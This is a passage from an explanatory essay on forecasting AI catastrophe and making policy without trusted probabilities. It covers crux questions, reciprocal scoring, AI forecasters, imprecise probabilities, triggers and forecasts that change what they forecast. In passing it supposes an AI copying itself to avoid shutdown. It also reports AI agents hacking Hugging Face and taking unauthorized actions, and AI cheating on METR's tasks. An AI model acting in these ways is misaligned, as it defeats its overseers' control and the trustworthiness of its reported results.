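0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%.

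The expected movement is the size of each change multiplied by its probability. Here it is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points. She can compare that with other questions, such as these two invented ones:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" | Expected movement | Share of possible information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system copy itself to avoid shutdown? | 30% | 24% | 4% | 8.4 points | 13% |
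| Does AI double a certain company's revenue? | 50% | 12% | 8% | 2 points | 0.7% |
| Does AI deliberately kill a thousand people? | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point | 2.4% |

The last column uses the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues chose. It shows how much learning the answer would improve the forecaster's expected logarithmic score, as a share of the improvement from learning whether the catastrophe happens. They prefer a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The revenue question ranks above the question about deaths on expected movement but below it on this measure.

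By this measure, the most useful question for each participant in the collaboration had a median value of about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. The first question in the table is therefore better than the best question most of them found.

The tree can continue from each branch. If a system copies itself, the forecaster might ask whether companies withdraw similar systems. Suppose she gives this a 50% chance, and her forecast would be 10% if they do and 38% if they don't. That question has an expected movement of 14 points on this branch. The same question would matter far less on the branch where no system copies itself.

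A question that is useful to one person may be useless to another. The concerned group's best question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The group's median forecast would be 6% if they did and 32% if they didn't, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change either way. The sceptics' own best question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median for extinction from AI to at least 5%. Each group would learn most from its own side changing its mind, but that doesn't tell us what would change the minds of the people it trusts.

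Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as advice. A forecaster who thinks strict AI laws would help may still say that catastrophe is more likely in worlds where the government passes them, because governments are more likely to pass such laws after something alarming has happened. Most participants in the collaboration seem to have answered this way, so their forecasts can't show which policies would reduce the risk.

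### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Even with a good crux, the final question can't be scored until 2100. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecast. If its members are trying to be right, the best guess at their forecast should usually be close to the best guess at the truth.

Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues tested the method in 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known. Forecasters rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes.

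It is unclear whether this carries over to AI risk. Suppose a forecaster has a good reason to believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but expects the other group to say 1%. Her best answer under reciprocal scoring is 1%, so her forecast leaves out what she knows. If everyone privately moves to 10% but expects the others to stay at 1%, they will all keep saying 1%. When a question resolves soon, the outcome exposes this kind of mistake, but on a question about 2100 it could last for decades.

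The 2022 tournament paid bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. The people who did this best also gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In a group where most forecasts are low, someone with a low forecast will therefore predict the others well, whether or not the group is right.

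### Watching the same people over time

Repeated panels such as LEAP can record who changes their mind, and why. The reasons matter because people can give the same forecast while expecting very different futures. In the late 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters mostly expected similar progress, but their written explanations conflicted. Some panellists attributed AI companies' high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without the companies needing more staff. A collapse in share prices would support the first view and force the second group to reconsider, but a single survey would show only that the two groups had agreed.

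A panel can also test whether people update as they said they would. The sceptics of 2023 said that a finding of dangerous abilities would raise their forecasts about tenfold. If METR reported such a finding, the institute could ask them to forecast again. Anyone who stayed at 0.1% would have to explain why, though they might have a good new reason.

The institute also hopes to learn what its most accurate forecasters believe about other topics. For example, a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a set of hard programming problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. If those superforecasters are right, their views on AGI may deserve more attention. The tournament's results give reason not to expect too much from this approach, although LEAP will eventually have many more resolved questions.

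### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, and are getting better at it. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of yes-or-no questions. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). A linear extrapolation estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

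In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of the people who gave early dates didn't think the result would mean much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objections it reports are reasonable.

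The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Because the institute tests several systems every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by luck. In February 2026 superforecasters still led overall. On questions taken from prediction markets, the best AI system's error was almost 50% higher than theirs.

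Metaculus has run more direct contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots. The humans came out ahead in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one margin was small enough to be luck. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot, and on a straight-line projection AI would catch up around June 2027.

Rankings in open tournaments can make bots look stronger than they are. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. But most entrants answered only some of the questions, and among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot also came 33rd. Stronger models have come out since these comparisons, so the best AI systems may already have caught up with the best people on short-term questions.

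AI could help by filling in large conditional trees, updating them every day and searching for cruxes that 22 people missed in eight weeks. But a good record on questions that resolve within months wouldn't show that an AI system can forecast AGI or alignment, for the same reason it doesn't show that superforecasters can.

There is a little evidence on how well people forecast over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock which found that experts beat simple base rates on some slow-moving political questions even 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate at that range than over two years or less.

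Such a test is harder to run on AI. Researchers can't just ask a current model to forecast 2025 from the standpoint of 2000, because its training data includes what happened in between, and models are bad at setting aside what they have learned. They could train a model only on text written before 2000, but it would have far less data to learn from, and its accuracy would reveal little about today's models. A model forecasting whether AI will be aligned might also be misaligned itself and have a reason to understate the risk.

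## Using forecasts in decisions when no probability can be trusted

Governments and companies have to decide how quickly to develop AI and how much to spend on making it safe long before anyone can check whether the forecasts were accurate. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base those decisions on probabilities of human extinction, because nobody has a sound way to estimate them.

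### The case for ignoring the numbers

One argument is that a government owes the people it restricts a justification. If it bans companies from releasing AI models openly because of a 10% risk of extinction, the companies can fairly ask where the 10% came from.

A forecaster might base a probability of extinction from AI on past cases, as car insurers do when they set prices. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is accurate enough for the business. For extinction from AI, people have tried counting animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

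A forecaster can also calculate a risk from theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Extinction from AI depends on future technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

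Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecasting record shows who is good at judging tiny risks, so trusting the people with the best records may not help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each must answer about a hundred million questions before the first is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

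This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1% make any difference, so a contest limited to rare events could expose the fault with about 1,000 questions. But it would have to use events like floods and coups, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that AI is unlike those events.

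### What a probability for a one-off event can mean

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. He points out that an engineer who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency would want to know which. He also gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, who might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. An oil company that uses the team's figures will do better over the years than one that picks figures at random, even though each event happens only once.

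Alexander answers the objection that people know too little about AI to give a probability by arguing that someone who really knew nothing would have to say there is a 50% chance that AI will destroy the world. Most people find 50% absurd, so they must be relying on some knowledge, such as the fact that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. A percentage is then the clearest way to report what they conclude from that knowledge.

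Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this in principle. They think the figures for AI are unreliable, not meaningless. Alexander's best evidence, the oil company example, relies on forecasters with a track record on questions that were later settled. It shows that a careful guess about a one-off event can be worth having, but it doesn't show that this holds for guesses about extinction from AI.

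Another reply is that nobody can avoid acting on some estimate. A government that lets companies train whatever they like is making a choice that would make sense if the risk were low, even if it refuses to name a probability. But that choice shows at most whether the government is treating the risk as above or below some threshold, and only if it decided by weighing benefits against harms. It may have rejected a ban on large training runs because it thinks the state has no right to impose one.

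Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose limits on AI development, and say such limits would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under their essay, it is hard to be so unsure about the risk and still confident that limits would increase it. Their claim is about the same unprecedented event as the forecasts they reject, and they left the argument for it to a later essay.

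### A range instead of a number

Alexander notes that 50% is the right answer both for a coin known to be fair and for one that may be biased in either direction. The same bet on the next toss makes sense for either coin. But the 50% alone doesn't show how much the estimate should change with new evidence. After ten heads in a row, it should stay at 50% for the fair coin but be a good deal higher for the doubtful one.

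Some philosophers and statisticians therefore represent weak evidence with a set of probability distributions, which they call an imprecise probability. Someone who can't decide between the superforecasters and the AI experts might put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.4% and 12%, without choosing a number within that range. New evidence shifts the whole range. If she learns something that is ten times as likely if this extinction will happen as if it won't, her range becomes 3.9% to 58%.

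The drawback is that she may be unable to rank her options. The usual rule is to prefer one option to another only if it does better under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, a precaution that looks worthwhile at 12% and wasteful at 0.4% is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, so she may choose either.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that this can lead people into plain mistakes. In a version of his example, someone's probability for AGI by 2035 runs from 20% to 80%. A friend offers her a bet that wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. At 20% she would expect to lose $5, so she is allowed to decline. The friend then offers the reverse bet, which wins $15 if AGI doesn't arrive by then and loses $10 if it does. At 80% she would expect to lose $5, so she is allowed to decline that one too. But taking both bets would have made her $5 whether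 or not AGI arrived by 2035. She can avoid this mistake if she knows about both bets in advance and considers them together, but governments rarely know which choices they will face next.

The ends of the range also need justifying. The 0.4% is roughly the superforecasters' median, and half of them gave less.

### When the exact figure matters

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. If the probability of the loss without the precaution is *p*, the expected benefit is *prL*, so the precaution is worth its cost when

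*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

If a precaution costs 1 and reduces the risk of losing 1,000 by 10%, the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. The table shows the expected gain after cost for this precaution and two others that differ only in cost, using four probability estimates from the 2022 tournament.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Cost 0.1 (threshold 0.1%) | Cost 1 (threshold 1%) | Cost 20 (threshold 20%) |
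|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | +0.28 | −0.62 | −19.6 |
| 1% (superforecasters' 75th percentile) | +0.9 | 0 | −19 |
| 3% (median AI expert) | +2.9 | +2 | −17 |
| 12% (AI experts' 75th percentile) | +11.9 | +11 | −8 |

All four forecasters should take the cheapest precaution and reject the most expensive one, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 30. Their disagreement changes the decision only for the precaution in the middle column.

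An error in *r* matters as much as an error in *p*. If the middle precaution removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the threshold would be 10%, and only the forecaster with the highest estimate in the table would adopt it. People argue about *p* in public far more than about *r*, perhaps because *p* sounds more dramatic. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that limits on AI development would increase the risk, *r* is negative for those limits, and no probability of extinction could justify them on these grounds.

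A huge *L* causes a different problem. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, so they might put *L* at a trillion instead of 1,000. The threshold then drops to one in 100 billion, and almost any precaution seems worth taking, including ones that conflict with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

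A better estimate may not be worth waiting for, even when forecasters disagree about whether to buy a precaution. Suppose an official thinks 0.4% and 12% are equally likely to be the right figure. The middle precaution then gains 5.2 on average. If she could learn the right figure first, she would skip the precaution in the low case and save 0.6. She gives that case a 50% chance, so learning the figure is worth 0.3, less than a third of the precaution's price. If she had put 95% on the low figure, her average probability would have been just under the threshold for buying the precaution, and learning the right figure would have been worth 0.55.

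### Choosing without an agreed probability

The official in that example still needed weights for the two estimates. Other methods do without them.

Researchers at RAND developed one of these methods, robust decision making, for problems such as long-term water planning. Analysts start with several plans, simulate each one under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and search the results for the conditions in which it fails. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan.

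A government might use this method to compare a new testing agency, which would take three years to staff, with emergency powers it could use immediately. The simulations would vary factors such as the date of AGI, the difficulty of alignment and the behaviour of other countries. They might show that the agency does acceptably in nearly every case unless AGI arrives within three years. Officials would then have to judge only whether such an early arrival is likely enough to guard against, which is easier than agreeing on a whole timeline. They could also look for ways to hire faster.

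The search can find only failures that the simulations allow for. If every run assumes that companies obey the agency, the search will miss any failure caused by companies disobeying it. A plan that fails in 5% of the runs also can't be assumed to have a 5% chance of failing. That would follow only if all the runs were equally likely, which the method was meant to avoid assuming.

Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, sort policies by how much their value depends on when AGI arrives, though they do not run such simulations. (They disclose that language models did the primary drafting of their report, while people directed and checked the work.) Technical experts in government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international talks would all be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if timelines are short, while waiting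 to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if they are long. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Policies that help in every scenario tend to be modest, and they may all fail in a scenario that calls for drastic action. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest timelines.

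Another method, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to minimise the largest possible regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been, given what happens. In this invented example, a government chooses between an emergency safety programme and a gradual one. The figures are total losses, including the cost of the programme, with the regret in brackets.

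| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 40 (0) | 70 (20) | 20 |
| Gradual programme | 100 (60) | 50 (0) | 60 |

The emergency programme has the smaller maximum regret, so a government that follows the rule would choose it even if everyone agreed that early arrival had only a 1% chance. By expected loss, the programme is better only if that chance is above 25%, because 0.25 × 60 equals 0.75 × 20. So the rule is a poor one when forecasters disagree about the exact probability but agree that it is well below 25%.

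Adding an option that the government rejects can also change which of the other options the rule favours. Suppose the government also considers having no programme at all, with a loss of 200 if AGI arrives early and 5 if it arrives late. The largest regret for this option is 160, so the government won't choose it. But the smallest possible loss from a late arrival is now 5, which raises the emergency programme's largest regret to 65, while the gradual programme's stays at 60. Under the rule, the government should therefore switch to the gradual programme. And although the rule needs no probabilities, it does need the losses, which for AGI are about as hard to estimate.

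*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends dropping such calculations and instead proposing options, criticising them, and choosing whichever best survives, with more rounds of criticism for more important decisions. This is a good way to expose bad plans. But "it won't be ready if AGI arrives in 2028" is a fair criticism of many plans, and someone still has to judge how much weight to give it.

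### Planning across a wide range of dates

Many decisions about AI involve a set of projects, so planners can prepare for several arrival dates at once. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which probably won't happen until AGI is nearly here and only crude responses are left.

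Ord wants governments and universities to hedge more against early arrival, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting later dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the American government may all have changed, so plans that depend on today's details could be useless. A later arrival would also leave time for slower projects, such as founding a field of research, training students or writing a book.

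He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then. The book is therefore worth about 80% of what it would be worth with no deadline. If a quicker project is sure to finish in time, the book is the better choice only if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good with no deadline.

That figure depends on Ord's own timeline. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028. At those odds, the book would have to do at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as much good as the quicker project, and probably more, because AI could also arrive between 2028 and the book's fifth year. Ord observes that someone's best option is often several times better than their next best. An exceptional slow project may therefore be worth starting under either timeline, while an ordinary one is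 worth starting only under Ord's.

Ord adds that AI safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which is a reason to do some of it soon even if AGI is far away.

### Plans with triggers

A planner can also put off part of a decision and state in advance what evidence would reopen it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers. For example, they say planners should revise any plan that assumes AGI will arrive late if AI systems can complete multi-week software projects without human help or automate more than half of AI research.

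These triggers are fairly concrete, but it isn't obvious whether AI has already met them. A project of two working weeks is about 80 hours. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds that only if cheating counts as success, and the trigger doesn't specify how to treat cheating or how often the AI has to succeed. The companies hold most of the data on the share of research that AI has automated, and Sarma and colleagues expect competition to make them reluctant to share it.

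Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages before expanding help for workers, but they have to create the programs in advance, because passing unemployment insurance laws and building retraining schemes takes years.

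A trigger can easily come too late. Suppose the danger begins when AI can do projects that take a person three years, or about 6,000 hours, and that preparing a response also takes three years. Preparation starts when AI's time horizon reaches 80 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 6,000 hours in 25 months, so the response is 11 months late. If it doubles every seven months, that takes 44 months, and the response is ready eight months early.

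If the fast trend holds, preparations would finish in time only if the trigger were set nine doublings before the danger, at tasks of about 12 hours. If the slow trend holds, that trigger would start preparations more than two years earlier than necessary. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the warning further.

Acting too soon also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues list rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, obstacles to open models that leave power with a few developers, and limits that hamper the use of AI for defence. Some of the damage would be invisible, because nobody can count the research that people decided not to do. They also point out that one can defend almost any precaution by mentioning a possible catastrophe. These drawbacks are a good reason to begin with preparations that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful anyway, but they don't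 show that waiting is safer.

Companies have sometimes acted only after something went wrong. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its own training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models run. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter, which had asked the government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but called for acting proactively next time.

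Committing to a response in advance would avoid that delay, but such commitments are hard to keep. Anthropic used to promise that if its AI reached a certain threshold, it would stop training unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. It made that promise when stopping was a distant prospect, and dropped it in February 2026, when it had more to lose by stopping. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

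Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, but none of these milestones changed policy much on its own. Thresholds are also hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them. For these reasons, they want triggers to prompt only a reassessment. A government can more easily keep a commitment to reassess, but that commitment doesn't require it to act on what it finds.

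### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts can affect when AGI arrives, as well as how hard people work on its safety. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. Manufacturers came to treat it as a schedule, because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind. A forecast that AGI is near could likewise speed its arrival by attracting money and talent, or frighten governments into slowing development.

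Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 if nobody slows its development and a 10% chance if governments do. If there is a 30% chance that they will, the overall forecast is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

Suppose the published figure alarms people, and the chance of a slowdown rises to 60%. The chance of AGI by 2029 then falls to 26%, so publishing the forecast has made it wrong.

In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that forecasters can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast if people's reactions vary smoothly with the published number. For example, if the chance of a slowdown always equalled the published figure, a forecast of 36% would remain correct after publication. But to find such a number, forecasters have to know how people will react, and nobody knows that for AGI.

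Publishing the 50% and the 10% separately is simpler. Both figures stay the same when the chance of a slowdown changes, and the gap between them shows what a slowdown would achieve. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change that chance.

Comparing two realistic policies also avoids a problem that another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised, which is that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. A forecast of AI with no effort at safety describes a world that won't exist, because getting a system to do what its users want is also part of building a good product.

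Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so building it is not like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave the speed of AI's progress since the summer as one of his reasons for wanting to slow it down.

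On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

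The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated how much this delay and two other measures would slow AI down in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The other two measures are waiting periods during which a company may not use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day period, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
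|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

In the model, he can impose a waiting period and leave everything else unchanged, so his estimates isolate its effect, which ordinary conditional forecasts often don't. But the estimates are no more reliable than the model, which did not predict this year's speed-up, and they are medians of wide distributions.

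Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one training run is far too small to matter, so the forecast would still count. It would no longer count if governments agreed to stop AI development for a year. Long waiting periods fall between these cases, and somebody has to decide whether they count as a substantial slowdown before anyone can score the forecast.

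Whether to adopt a measure that gains time also depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risk very small, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a delay of two months removes little of the risk. If Amodei is right, the same delay could be much more valuable, provided that developers spend the time on safety.
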